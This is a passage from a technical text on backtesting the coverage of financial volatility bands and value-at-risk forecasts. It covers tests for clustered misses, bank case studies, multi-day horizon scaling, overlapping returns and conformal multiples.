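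| Success | 437 | 27 | 464 | 5.8 |
| Miss | 27 | 8 | 35 | 22.9 |
| Either | 464 | 35 | 499 | 7.0 |

If misses were independent, about 2.5 of the 35 days after a miss would have been misses too. To judge whether 8 is too many, the analyst compares the probability of the data under two separate miss rates with their probability under a single rate. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of pairs in which outcome $j$ followed outcome $i$, let $\hat\pi_{ij}$ be the share of days after $i$ that had outcome $j$, and let $\hat\pi_j$ be the share of all days with that outcome. The statistic is

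$$LR_{ind} = 2\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\ln\frac{\hat\pi_{ij}}{\hat\pi_j}.$$

Here it equals

$$2\left[8\ln\frac{0.2286}{0.0701} + 27\ln\frac{0.7714}{0.9299} + 27\ln\frac{0.0582}{0.0701} + 437\ln\frac{0.9418}{0.9299}\right] = 9.9.$$

The critical value is 3.84, as in the test of the rate, so the test rejects independence, with a p-value of about 0.2 percent. It would also have rejected independence if only six misses had come directly after another miss, but not if only five had.

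Adding the statistic for the rate, about 3.8, gives a joint statistic of 13.7 for conditional coverage. This is well above the critical value of 5.99 for a test of two restrictions, so the bands fail, although they passed the test of the rate alone. On days after a miss, the bands contained the return only 77 percent of the time, which suggests that predicted volatility rises too slowly when markets become turbulent.

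### Clusters with gaps in them

The Markov test detects only dependence between one day and the next, but many clusters are more spread out. Suppose the true miss rate is 11 percent in the first 250 days and 3 percent in the next 250. The expected total is again 35 misses, but only about three would directly follow another miss, barely above the 2.5 expected under independence. With exactly three, the Markov statistic is 0.1. However, comparing 28 misses in the first 250 days with 7 in the next 250 gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 14.4.

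Looking back more than one day helps detect slower clusters. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (Pajhede, 2015) compares the miss rate on days with at least one miss in the previous $k$ days with the rate on all other days. With $k = 1$ this is the Markov test. In simulations with 1,000 days, setting $k = 10$ roughly doubled the share of poor forecasts that the test rejected. No value of $k$ is obviously right, because slow clusters can go undetected when $k$ is small, and a larger $k$ excludes more days at the start of the sample. Pajhede suggests 5, 10 or 20, which correspond to a week, two weeks and a month of trading.

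#### Durations between misses

Duration tests use the number of days from one miss to the next. If the forecast is correct, the probability that the next miss comes exactly $d$ days later is $(1-p)^{d-1}p$, so the chance of a miss today is $p$ however long ago the last one was. When misses cluster, that chance is high shortly after a miss and falls as more days pass without one. In the example with two different years, the average gap is about 9 days in the first year and 33 in the second, compared with 14 if the miss rate were 7 percent throughout.

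In 2004, Peter Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier published a test based on the time between misses. The analyst fits a model in which the chance of a miss can change with the time since the last one, and compares its likelihood with that of a model in which the chance is a constant $p$. The gaps at the two ends of the sample are incomplete, so they enter the likelihood only as gaps of at least the recorded length. The test needs several misses, and a 99 percent band may not produce enough in a single year.

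#### Counts in blocks

Dumitrescu and colleagues divide the sample into blocks of $N$ days and count the misses in each. If the forecast has conditional coverage, the counts are independent draws from a binomial distribution with mean $Np$ and variance $Np(1-p)$. The simplest version of their test checks two averages across blocks, which should both be zero. One is the count minus $Np$, which measures the rate. The other is the sum

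$$\sum_{s \neq t}(I_s - p)(I_t - p)$$

over all pairs of days in the block. This sum is large when a block contains several misses, even if no two are on neighbouring days. In the two-year example with blocks of 25 days, the variance of the counts would be about 2.7, whereas a constant miss rate of 7 percent would give 1.6.

Dumitrescu and colleagues simulated returns with changing volatility and forecast the 95 percent value at risk by historical simulation over the previous 250 days. This method reacts slowly to changes in volatility, so its misses cluster. All tests had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The table shows the percentage of simulated samples in which each test rejected the forecasts.

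| Days tested | Rate alone | Markov, joint | Block counts, $N = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 22.9 | 33.6 | 52.3 |
| 500 | 14.8 | 33.3 | 71.2 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 43.7 | 90.9 |
| 1,500 | 12.9 | 49.8 | 97.2 |

More data makes the block test much better at detecting faults in historical simulation, but makes the rate test worse. In long samples, historical simulation keeps the average miss rate close to its target, so clustering of misses is almost the only fault left to detect.

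The difference between the tests also appears in real data. Dumitrescu and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to 1,000 daily returns on Japan's Nikkei index and tested its 95 percent intervals on the next 250. The Markov test did not reject independence (p = 0.62), but the block test did (p = 0.048). For conditional coverage as a whole, the p-values were 0.34 for the Markov test and 0.002 for the block test.

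#### Regressions on what the forecaster knew

The tests so far use only the record of misses. Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli proposed a regression that can include anything else the forecaster knew. Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, use a logit version, which keeps the fitted probabilities between 0 and 1:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t} = a + b\,I_{t-1} + c\,V_t,$$

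where $\pi_t$ is the probability of a miss on day $t$ and $V_t$ is the value-at-risk forecast. For a forecast with conditional coverage, $b$ and $c$ are zero and $a$ equals $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, or −2.94 for a miss rate of 5 percent. A likelihood-ratio test checks all three conditions together.

Berkowitz and colleagues compared the tests on simulated profits and losses modelled on four trading desks of a large bank, again with historical simulation as the faulty forecast. The next table shows the percentage of simulations in which each test rejected that forecast, for 95 percent value at risk over 1,000 days. The tests here have a false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

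| Desk | Rate alone | Markov | Durations | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 25.1 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| 2 | 16.4 | 27.6 | 78.4 | 70.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 27.8 | 83.8 | 72.9 |

On desks 1 and 3, the test of the miss rate rejected the faulty forecasts less often than it would reject correct ones. The rolling window pulls the miss rate towards 5 percent, so the number of misses varies less than it would if they were independent. The regression was the only test that worked on desk 3, probably because it includes the value-at-risk figure itself. When a forecast lags behind the market, a low figure can be a sign that the forecast is too low. These results concern one kind of faulty forecast, so they do not show that the regression is the best test for other kinds, such as a GARCH band with the wrong tails.

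Such tests may rest on little evidence, as the bank's actual forecasts show. Desk 4 had four losses beyond its 99 percent value at risk in 623 days. The tests of the rate and of next-day dependence did not reject its forecasts, but a test of correlation at lags of up to five days did, with a p-value of 0.9 percent. The size of the statistic suggests that only two of the four misses fell within a week of each other. With 250 days at the 99 percent level, one of the duration tests rejected correct forecasts 53 percent of the time instead of 10 percent when it used large-sample critical values, so simulated critical values are essential here.

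Regressions also suit volatility that rises and falls on a regular schedule. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, show that the Markov test is inappropriate for such volatility, and propose a regression-based test and a modified Markov test. When they applied these to intraday returns on FTSE 100 futures, their conclusions about the same forecasts depended on the test.

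The toy market with turbulent Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays shows why. Its fixed band misses 11.4 percent of returns on those days and almost none on the other two. A calm day follows each miss on Monday or Wednesday, so misses are slightly less common after a miss (3.8 percent) than after a success (7.1 percent). That difference is too small to detect in 500 days. But a regression on the weekday would compare about 34 misses in 300 turbulent days with none in 200 calm ones, giving a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 36.

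### Six banks in 1998

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined the daily 99 percent value at risk of six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Judged by the number of exceedances, the banks were too cautious. Losses exceeded the value at risk only 16 times in 3,640 daily forecasts, less than half of the 36 expected at the nominal 1 percent rate.

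Of the 16 misses, 14 came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. In those three months the miss rate was 14 in 385, or 3.6 percent, more than three times the intended rate. At all other times it was 2 in 3,255, or 0.06 percent. The banks' value-at-risk figures were far too high in ordinary markets and too low during the crisis. The misses were also large. At one bank, the losses that exceeded value at risk did so by an average of 5.8 standard deviations of daily profit and loss.

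The formal tests detected only part of this clustering. Bank 2 had six misses in 581 days, almost exactly 1 percent, and five of them came in the turbulent quarter. The Markov test rejected independence with a p-value of 4.6 percent. The joint test did not reject, because it also takes into account the overall miss rate, which was so close to its target that it weakened the evidence of clustering. Bank 1 had three misses, all in the same quarter, but passed the Markov test with a p-value of 86 percent because no two were on neighbouring days.

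Berkowitz and O'Brien explain how the figures could be too cautious and also too slow to adjust. Regulators required the volatility estimates to reflect at least a year of data, which kept them from responding quickly to a crisis. Some banks added up separate figures for currencies, interest rates and other positions, as if all would suffer their worst losses on the same day. The banks also left fee income out of the forecasts but counted it in the profits. They also had an incentive to avoid the penalty for more than four exceptions a year.

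For comparison, Berkowitz and O’Brien fitted a GARCH(1,1) model with normal errors to each bank's past profits and losses, without any information on what the bank held. The model's value at risk was lower on average than the bank's own at five of the six banks. The model had 43 misses overall, or 1.2 percent, which is close to the target. In the turbulent quarter, its value at risk rose by 80 to 250 percent at four of the five banks that had misses then, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20 and +30 percent. It adapted much faster than the banks' figures, but it had started from a lower level, and the model still missed 20 times in that quarter, a rate of 5.2 percent.

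### Success rates by market state

A direct way to check whether the success rate holds in turbulent markets is to group days by market conditions and compute the rate for each group. Predicted volatility is the easiest measure to group by, since every forecaster has it. If the rate is well below target when predicted volatility is high, the volatility forecasts probably do not rise enough in turbulent markets.

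Misses that are more common on days with low predicted volatility suggest noisy forecasts. Suppose true volatility is constant and the forecaster estimates it from 20 days of normally distributed returns. The lowest estimates are then low only by chance, which makes the bands too narrow on those days. Bands meant to cover 95 percent of returns cover about 87 percent on the fifth of days with the lowest predicted volatility and about 98 percent on the fifth with the highest.

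Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, sorted days by the VIX, an index of the implied volatility of S&P 500 options. They studied 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 large American stocks on 3,520 trading days from 2012 to 2025. They built 90 percent intervals for the next day's price range rather than its return, measuring the range as the logarithm of the ratio of the day's highest price to its lowest. Their forecast combined the previous day's range with the average ranges over the last 5 and 22 days. They set the interval's half-width from the sizes of the last 250 forecast errors, with a small adjustment after each success or miss to keep the long-run success rate on target.

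Success rates, in percent, were:

| VIX on the previous day | Days | Funds | Stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 2,634 | 91.6 | 91.1 |
| 20 to 30 | 730 | 87.5 | 88.9 |
| 30 or more | 156 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| All days | 3,520 | 90.03 | 90.02 |

The overall success rates were almost exactly on target, but on the most turbulent days the intervals missed at more than twice the intended rate. Those days make up only 4.4 percent of the sample, so success rates of 90.7 percent for the funds and 90.6 percent for the stocks on the other days offset the shortfall.

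#### How certain is the shortfall?

The fund panel has 1,716 forecasts on the 156 turbulent days, but market shocks make these far from independent across funds and from one day to the next. Han and Lin therefore used a block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of 20 consecutive days and keeps all assets on a given day together. The 95 percent range for the turbulent success rate was 62.8 to 87.0 percent for the funds and 66.2 to 87.5 percent for the stocks. The gap between turbulent and other days was 14.9 percentage points for the funds (range 3.8 to 27.8) and 13.0 points for the stocks (range 3.2 to 24.4).

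There is good evidence of a shortfall, but its size is very uncertain. The range for the funds implies a standard error of about 6 percentage points, the same as roughly 50 independent forecasts would give. The stock panel adds less evidence than it seems to, because it covers the same days and the same 13 turbulent episodes. It also includes only companies with complete price histories.

The shortfall persisted when Han and Lin changed the model or the definition of turbulence. When they added the previous day's VIX to the forecast, success rates in turbulent markets were 74.6 percent for funds and 76.4 percent for stocks. When they defined turbulence by the S&P 500 fund's volatility over the previous 22 days, the rates were 73.1 percent for funds and 76.0 percent for stocks. That definition covered only 56 days, most of which also had a high VIX.

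#### Remembering earlier crises

Han and Lin attribute the shortfall to relying on only the last 250 errors. After a long calm, few or none of these come from the previous crisis, so the intervals are too narrow when turbulence returns. They instead keep the latest 125 errors and store up to 125 older ones in separate banks for low, middle and high VIX. Each forecast uses the latest errors and the bank for the current VIX level. The next table compares this method with other choices of past errors on the 156 turbulent days.

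| Past errors used | Success rate, funds (percent) | Success rate, stocks (percent) | Width, funds (latest 250 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 250 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 1.00 |
| Latest only, same number as the remedy | 78.0 | 79.8 | 1.10 |
| Latest, plus older ones from any state | 77.1 | 79.2 | 1.05 |
| Latest, plus stored ones from the same state (the remedy) | 84.8 | 86.2 | 1.32 |
| Latest, plus all older ones from the same state | 90.1 | 90.9 | 1.62 |
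| Latest 250, with more weight on recent ones and similar states | 86.7 | 87.4 | 1.50 |

Using older errors regardless of market state hardly helped, so the improvement came from using errors from similar markets. The improvement was largest when turbulence had just returned. The interval score penalises both width and misses. For the funds, the remedy's advantage on this score was about four times as large in the first five turbulent days of an episode as later on, and for the stocks it was two and a half times as large. But the remedy did better in only 10 of the 13 episodes for the funds and 9 for the stocks.

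Forgetting older errors seems to be only part of the explanation. The method in the last row of the table also keeps only the latest 250 errors, yet it covered slightly more than the remedy, with wider intervals. A more basic problem may be that the half-width comes from errors in their original units, so it does not grow in proportion to the forecast. A volatility-scaled band widens as soon as predicted volatility rises. Its shortfall in turbulent markets could therefore be much smaller than 14 points, and Han and Lin's figures should not be applied to it directly.

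### Rolling success rates

Many analysts plot a rolling success rate, which is the share of successes over the last $m$ days. The chart shows when a band began to fail, without the need to define market states. But the rate is very noisy. With 95 percent bands and a 100-day window, its standard error is 2.2 percentage points even if misses are independent.

Even a correct forecast will therefore have low points in the chart. If its misses are independent, it has roughly a 90 percent chance of at least one 100-day stretch with a success rate of 90 percent or lower over ten years of 250 trading days each. A stretch picked for its low success rate, like the worst result in a table, cannot be tested as an ordinary sample.

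Neighbouring points on a rolling coverage chart share almost all of their data, so the points in a long dip are not independent evidence of low coverage. If misses are independent, the correlation between two points $j$ days apart is $1 - j/m$, where $m$ is the window length in days. For points ten days apart in a 100-day window, this is 0.9. Each miss lowers the line by one percentage point when it enters the window and raises it by the same amount when it leaves 100 days later, whatever happens in the market that day. A recovery in the chart may therefore mean only that an old cluster of misses has left the window.

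The rolling rate is also slow to show a drop in coverage. Suppose the market in the example at the start of this section turns turbulent after a long calm, so that true coverage falls from 97 to 77 percent. After 20 turbulent days, the 100-day rate will average 0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 77 = 93 percent, which is within one standard error of the target. A shorter window reacts faster but is noisier, with a standard error of 4.9 points for 20 days. Rolling rates help find periods to investigate, but separate blocks are better for testing because they do not overlap.

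### States known beforehand and days picked by their outcome

Success rates by market state are evidence about conditional coverage only if the forecaster could have known the state when issuing the band. Han and Lin met this condition by using the previous day's VIX and fixing the thresholds of 20 and 30 before the evaluation. The same day's closing VIX would be unsuitable because it jumps when the market falls sharply, so a high value partly reflects the return the band was meant to cover.

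Selecting days by their returns makes even a perfect forecast look bad. Suppose returns are normal with a constant volatility of 1.2 percent, and the forecaster knows this. A 95 percent band then runs from −2.35 to +2.35 percent. To see how the band performs in crashes, an analyst selects the days on which the market fell by more than 2 percent. These are 4.8 percent of all days, and on more than half of them the market fell by more than 2.35 percent, so the success rate is 48 percent. If the analyst defined a crash as a fall of more than 2.4 percent, the success rate would be zero, because every such fall is outside the band.

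Choosing whole periods by their results has the same effect, but weaker. Over ten years, a correct 95 percent band with independent misses has about a 90 percent chance of at least one calendar month with four or more misses. In a month of 21 trading days, that is a success rate of 81 percent or lower. Reporting only the worst month would therefore make almost any correct forecast look unreliable.

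Berkowitz and O'Brien also chose their turbulent quarter after the losses had occurred, so its miss rate of 3.6 percent is probably higher than a fair estimate for future crises. That choice cannot explain the whole cluster, because fewer than two of the 16 misses would have fallen in those three months if they had been spread evenly. To estimate how a band will do in the next crisis, an analyst needs a rule that would have marked days as turbulent in advance, and must count every day the rule marks, including days when nothing happened.

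## What changes when the forecast covers more than one day?

A fund that reports monthly, or a bank that takes ten days to sell a position, needs an interval for the whole period. Most volatility forecasts cover one day, so the forecaster has to convert them to the longer period. Longer periods also leave fewer separate outcomes to test, and errors in the forecast of the mean return matter more.

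### Scaling by the square root of time

Logarithmic returns add up, so a 20-day return is the sum of 20 daily returns. If the daily returns are uncorrelated and all have volatility $\sigma$, their variances also add up, so the variance over $h$ days is $h\sigma^2$ and the volatility is $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. A daily volatility of 1.2 percent becomes 5.4 percent over 20 trading days, and the band at $k = 2$ is about ±10.7 percent.

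This square-root-of-time rule is still the most common way to change the holding period, especially from one day to ten, according to *A novel scaling approach for unbiased adjustment of risk estimators* (2023). Banks have also applied it to much longer periods. *Horizon Problems and Extreme Events in Financial Risk Management* (Christoffersen, Diebold and Schuermann, 1998) notes that many banks needed annual figures for allocating capital, which tempted them to multiply a one-day volatility by $\sqrt{252}$.

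Correlation between daily returns makes the square-root-of-time rule inaccurate, but usually not by much. If each day's return has a correlation of 0.05 with the previous day's, and the correlation falls geometrically at longer lags, 20-day volatility is about 5 percent higher than the rule implies.

Scaling a percentile, such as value at risk, also requires normal returns. *On Time-scaling of Risk and the Square–root–of–time Rule* shows that the rule understates risk when prices sometimes jump. Suppose daily returns are normal with a volatility of 1 percent, but on one day in 200 the price falls by an extra 10 percent. The one-day 99 percent value at risk is only 2.57 percent, because jumps occur on fewer than 1 percent of days. The rule scales this to 8.1 percent over ten days. But the chance of at least one jump in ten days is nearly 5 percent, and ten-day losses exceed 8.1 percent about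 4 percent of the time, four times as often as intended.

Without such jumps, the normal distribution tends to fit returns better over longer periods. If daily returns are independent and follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, their kurtosis exceeds the normal value by 6. The excess falls to 0.3 for the sum of 20 daily returns. Volatility clustering slows this convergence, so real monthly returns have heavier tails than they would if daily returns were independent.

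### When volatility drifts back to its average

The rule assumes that today's volatility will last for the whole period. In a GARCH(1,1) model it won't, because the variance moves back towards its long-run level $V$. Write $\phi$ for $\alpha + \beta$, which is called the persistence. Taking expectations of the GARCH recursion shows that the gap between the expected variance and $V$ shrinks by the factor $\phi$ each day. The expected variance on the $j$th day ahead is therefore $V + \phi^{\,j-1}(\hat\sigma^2_{t+1} - V)$. If daily returns are uncorrelated, the variance over $h$ days is the sum:

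$$hV + (\hat\sigma^2_{t+1} - V)\,\frac{1-\phi^h}{1-\phi}.$$

If long-run volatility is 1 percent a day and persistence is 0.97, the fraction in the formula equals 15.2 over 20 days. When daily volatility starts at 2 percent, the 20-day variance is 20 + 3 × 15.2 = 65.6, so 20-day volatility is 8.1 percent. The square-root rule gives $2\sqrt{20}$, or 8.9 percent, so its band is too wide. When daily volatility starts at 0.5 percent, the model gives 2.9 percent and the rule gives only 2.2 percent, so the rule's band is too narrow.

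| Starting volatility (percent) | Days | Scaled volatility (percent) | GARCH volatility (percent) | Coverage of scaled 95 percent band (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 95.5 |
| 2.0 | 20 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 97.0 |
| 2.0 | 60 | 15.5 | 12.0 | 98.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 92.9 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 86.5 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 77.6 |

The figures in the last column are calculated by assuming that the GARCH model is right and that multi-day returns are normal, although they are only approximately normal in such a model. The coverage error is much larger in calm markets. If a quiet day's volatility is scaled up to 20 days, the return falls outside the interval nearly three times as often as it should.

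An EWMA does not avoid the errors of the square-root rule. It has no long-run level, so its variance forecast is the same for every future day, and adding these forecasts up gives exactly the square-root rule.

Christoffersen, Diebold and Schuermann illustrate the problem over 90 days with $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\beta = 0.85$. They use Drost and Nijman's 1993 result that if daily returns follow a GARCH(1,1) process, $h$-day returns follow one too, with persistence $\phi^h$. Here $\phi = \alpha + \beta = 0.95$, and $0.95^{90}$ is about 0.01, so volatility in one 90-day period is almost no help in predicting volatility in the next. Scaled volatility is right on average, but it fluctuates widely when it should hardly move. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that it can't be defended as the cautious choice, because it is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. These errors partly offset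 each other, so an overall success rate can hide them.

The accuracy of the GARCH formula depends on its persistence estimate. If daily volatility starts at 0.5 percent, 20-day volatility is 3.3 percent with a persistence of 0.94 and 2.5 percent with a persistence of 0.99.

### How far ahead is volatility predictable?

Christoffersen and colleagues distrusted such formulas because the best approximation to daily volatility need not yield the best one for monthly volatility. They tested predictability without a volatility model. Using the Dow Jones Composite index of 65 stocks from 1974 to April 1998, they computed separate returns over periods of 1 to 20 days and drew a constant band of two standard deviations at each horizon. If volatility is predictable at some horizon, the misses of a constant band should cluster. The misses clearly clustered at horizons of up to a week. Results were mixed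 at two to three weeks, and there was no clustering beyond that. Tests on stocks, bonds and currencies in four countries gave similar results, and they concluded that volatility is largely unpredictable beyond 10 or 15 trading days.

I think that conclusion is too strong. The index data contain only 316 separate 20-day periods, in which a band of two standard deviations would miss about 14 times if returns were normal. If misses were independent, fewer than one of the 14 would directly follow another on average. Even if volatility clustering tripled the number of consecutive misses, the increase would be hard to detect with a test.

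Brownlees, Engle and Kelly, in *A practical guide to volatility forecasting through calm and storm*, compared models of the GARCH family on share indices and exchange rates, mainly from 1990 to 2008. One-day forecasts approximated volatility during the 2008 crisis well. At horizons of up to a month, the surge in volatility should still have been inside risk managers' 1 percent confidence intervals. This suggests that the models were still working, but the success is modest, because an outcome inside such an interval can still be a nasty surprise and 2008 was a single episode.

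Brownlees and colleagues also found that the ranking of the models changed little with the horizon, so a forecaster may not need a different model for each horizon. Kilic, of the Federal Reserve Board, however, concludes that performance depends mainly on capturing the persistence and nonlinear movements that matter most at each horizon.

### Overlapping returns

A forecaster who issues a 20-day interval every day for 500 days gets 500 outcomes. But neighbouring outcomes share 19 of their 20 daily returns, and the data contain only about 25 non-overlapping 20-day periods. At 95 percent coverage, the binomial standard error of the measured coverage rate is 1.0 percentage point for 500 independent forecasts and 4.4 points for 25.

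The true standard error of the overlapping success rate lies between these figures. If daily returns are independent and normal, with known volatility, it is about 2.9 percentage points, the same as for 56 independent forecasts. A success rate of 90 percent is then 1.7 standard errors below target, compared with five under the naive formula. Volatility clustering can make the true standard error larger.

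Overlap also makes the tests for clustering unreliable. Diebold and colleagues proved that correct forecasts give independent results, but only for forecasts one period ahead. With 20-day returns and a correct 95 percent band, the chance of a miss on the day after a miss is about 71 percent, because the two returns share 19 of their 20 days. The Markov test would therefore reject almost any correct forecast.

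The simplest way to avoid overlap is to keep only every 20th forecast. The usual tests apply to the remaining 25 returns, but this discards information and leaves the standard error at 4.4 points. The result also depends on which of the 20 possible starting days is used.

Testing all 20 sub-series separately removes that choice. The first contains forecasts 1, 21, 41 and so on, and the second starts at forecast 2. Misses within each sub-series should be independent if the forecasts are right. Because the sub-series overlap, the analyst applies the Bonferroni correction and tests each at the 0.25 percent level. A sub-series of 25 forecasts then fails only if it has at least six misses, which is a success rate of 76 percent or lower. The method is safe but has very little power in a sample this small.

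A third option is to keep all 500 outcomes and estimate how much the overlap matters. With $\hat\gamma_j$ for the covariance between misses $j$ days apart, and $\hat\gamma_0$ for their variance, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j\right]}.$$

Software usually gives the more distant covariances less weight, because otherwise the sum can turn negative. This dependence-robust standard error makes the best use of the data when the sample is long. But in 500 days the misses may come in only three or four clumps, too few to estimate 19 covariances reliably. For a sample that small, I would report the rate from all the overlapping returns and calculate its standard error by simulating the forecasting model.

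Overlapping periods can mislead when fitting intervals as well as when testing them. Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019), in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, simulated series of 260 days and set the limits of 90 percent intervals from percentiles of past overlapping averages. The intervals for 20-day averages covered 85 percent of outcomes in the most favourable simulation. Those for 130-day averages covered 48 percent, because 260 days contain 131 such averages but only two that don't overlap.

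### Ending inside the band or staying inside it

A 20-day band is normally a forecast of the return at the end of the 20 days. If the price leaves the band on day 8 and comes back by day 20, the forecast still counts as a success. Someone with a stop-loss order, which sells automatically at a set price, cares whether the price left the band at any point during the 20 days.

The two probabilities differ greatly. Take a driftless random walk with normal steps and watch it continuously. Let the band extend $k$ standard deviations of the final return to either side, at the same width throughout. The probability that the path never leaves it is

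$$\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^n}{2n+1}\exp\left(-\frac{(2n+1)^2\pi^2}{8k^2}\right).$$

| Multiple $k$ | Ends inside (percent) | Never leaves (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3 | 37.1 |
| 1.96 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 99.5 |

For wide bands, the path is about twice as likely to leave the band at some point as to end outside it, because a path that touches an edge is equally likely to finish above or below that edge. A band that holds the whole path 95 percent of the time therefore needs a multiple of about 2.24, instead of the 1.96 needed for the endpoint alone.

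Checking only the daily closes misses some exits from the interval. Over 20 days, roughly 48 percent of paths have every close within one standard deviation, compared with 37 percent that stay within it when the price is monitored continuously. A table of whole-path success rates must therefore state how often the analyst checked the price.

### The mean grows faster than the volatility

The expected return grows in proportion to time, while volatility grows with the square root of time. *A novel scaling approach* therefore adds the mean separately when scaling to a long horizon. With a daily mean of 0.03 percent and a volatility of 1 percent, the mean is 0.03 standard deviations over one day, 0.13 over 20 days and 0.47 over 250. A 95 percent band centred on zero would still cover 94.8 percent of 20-day returns, but only 92.4 percent of 250-day returns. About nine in ten of the 250-day misses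 would be above the band.

Estimating the mean brings its own error, and that error grows with the horizon too. With independent returns and a mean estimated from the last $N$ days, the one-day error variance of $\sigma^2(1 + 1/N)$ becomes, over $h$ days,

$$h\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{h}{N}\right).$$

For 130 days and a year of data, the second term raises the standard deviation by 22 percent.

### Stock returns over 20 to 130 days

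This error explains much of what Chudý and colleagues found when they tested bands on S&P 500 returns from 1926 to 2014. They fitted every method to the previous 260 days and forecast the average daily return over the next 20 to 130 days, which is the same as forecasting the total return. Their test periods did not overlap, which left 1,163 forecasts at 20 days and 178 at 130. They judged only the outcome at the end of each period, not the path. Success rates for the 90 percent bands, in percent, were:

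| Method | 20 days | 30 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past volatility, square-root scaling | 87.7 | 87.4 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 78.2 |
| Volatility from a model of rolling averages | 85.2 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 76.0 |
| Volatility from a model of daily returns | 83.3 | 80.4 | 81.4 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 68.7 |
| Resampled past returns | 89.9 | 89.2 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 81.6 |
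| Müller and Watson, simple | 86.1 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 84.9 |
| Müller and Watson, robust | 92.0 | 94.6 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 96.9 | 96.1 |

The top three methods multiply a volatility estimate by a quantile, as a volatility-scaled band does. The first scales long-run volatility, which allows for correlation between daily returns, by the square-root rule. The resampling method is a block bootstrap that needs no volatility forecast. The two methods by Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson base the interval's width on the slow movements in the past year's returns.

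Coverage of the square-root band falls steadily as the horizon grows. The band's formula leaves out the error in the estimated mean. With independent normal returns and the right volatility, that omission alone would reduce coverage to 88.7 percent at 20 days, 86.2 at 60, 84.4 at 90 and 82.1 at 130. The actual rates are about one percentage point lower up to 90 days. At 130 days the gap is four points, but the standard error is more than two points. The simple Müller–Watson band includes the factor $1 + h/N$ to account for the error in the mean, and its coverage shows no steady decline.

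The robust version also allows for slow shifts in the mean and for very long-lasting correlations. Its coverage is high because its bands are wide. At 130 days its typical width was 1.43 times the range that held the middle 90 percent of actual outcomes, compared with 0.70 for the square-root band. Its 67 percent bands covered 82.1 percent of outcomes at that horizon, so they were far too wide for stock returns.

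The daily model did worst, even though it could use the GARCH variance formula. Chudý and colleagues tried it with and without GARCH and reported whichever coverage was better, so the table overstates the model's performance. A year of data is probably too little to estimate up to eight terms for the mean plus the variance terms. A forecaster can fit the volatility model to many more years of returns, which also makes the estimate of the mean more precise.

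## What does a success rate show when the multiple is set from past errors?

If standardised returns are not normal, a multiple taken from the normal distribution gives the wrong coverage even when the volatility forecast is good. A forecaster can avoid assuming a distribution by setting the multiple from past forecast errors. The multiple is then chosen to reach the nominal success rate, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the volatility forecast is good.

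### Quantiles of past standardised returns

Filtered historical simulation keeps the volatility forecast but replaces the normal quantile with a quantile of past standardised returns. For example, *Comparative Evaluation of VaR Models* (2025) uses the last 200 standardised returns, so the 95 percent value at risk is the predicted volatility times roughly the tenth-lowest return. Barigozzi and Hallin set the edges of their GARCH bands this way, and the one-day bootstrap of Pascual and colleagues does nearly the same when it skips refitting.

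The forecaster can also think of the method as rescaling old returns to today's predicted volatility. A fall of 2 percent on a day with a predicted volatility of 0.8 percent becomes a fall of 3 percent if today's predicted volatility is 1.2 percent. *Discriminating modelling approaches for Point in Time Economic Scenario Generation* (2021) rescales S&P 500 returns with the VIX, but it divides each day's return by the VIX's closing value on the same day. That value already reflects the return, so the worst returns look milder than they were.

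Estimates of extreme quantiles are imprecise. With 200 past values, the 99 percent value at risk depends on the second-lowest. If standardised returns are independent and their distribution doesn't change, the next one falls below that value 2/201, or 1.0 percent, of the time on average. But the true probability varies from one set of 200 days to another, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to fit a smooth curve (a generalised Pareto distribution) to all losses beyond a high threshold, so that the estimate uses more than one or two values.

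### The conformal multiple

Conformal prediction turns any forecast into an interval by ranking past errors. In the split version, the forecaster fits the model on one part of the data and computes a score for each outcome in another part, the calibration set. For a volatility-scaled band, the natural score is the absolute standardised return. With $n$ scores and a promised miss rate $p$, the multiple is the score with rank

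$$\lceil (1-p)(n+1) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest and rounding up.

The ten standardised returns used earlier have absolute values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.2 and 2.5. For an 80 percent band, 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 rounds up to 9, so the multiple is the ninth value, 2.2. A normal distribution would give 1.28. For a 90 percent band the multiple is the tenth value, 2.5. A 95 percent band would need an eleventh value, and there are only ten, so the band has to be infinitely wide. A finite 95 percent band needs at least 19 values, and a finite 99 percent band at least 99.

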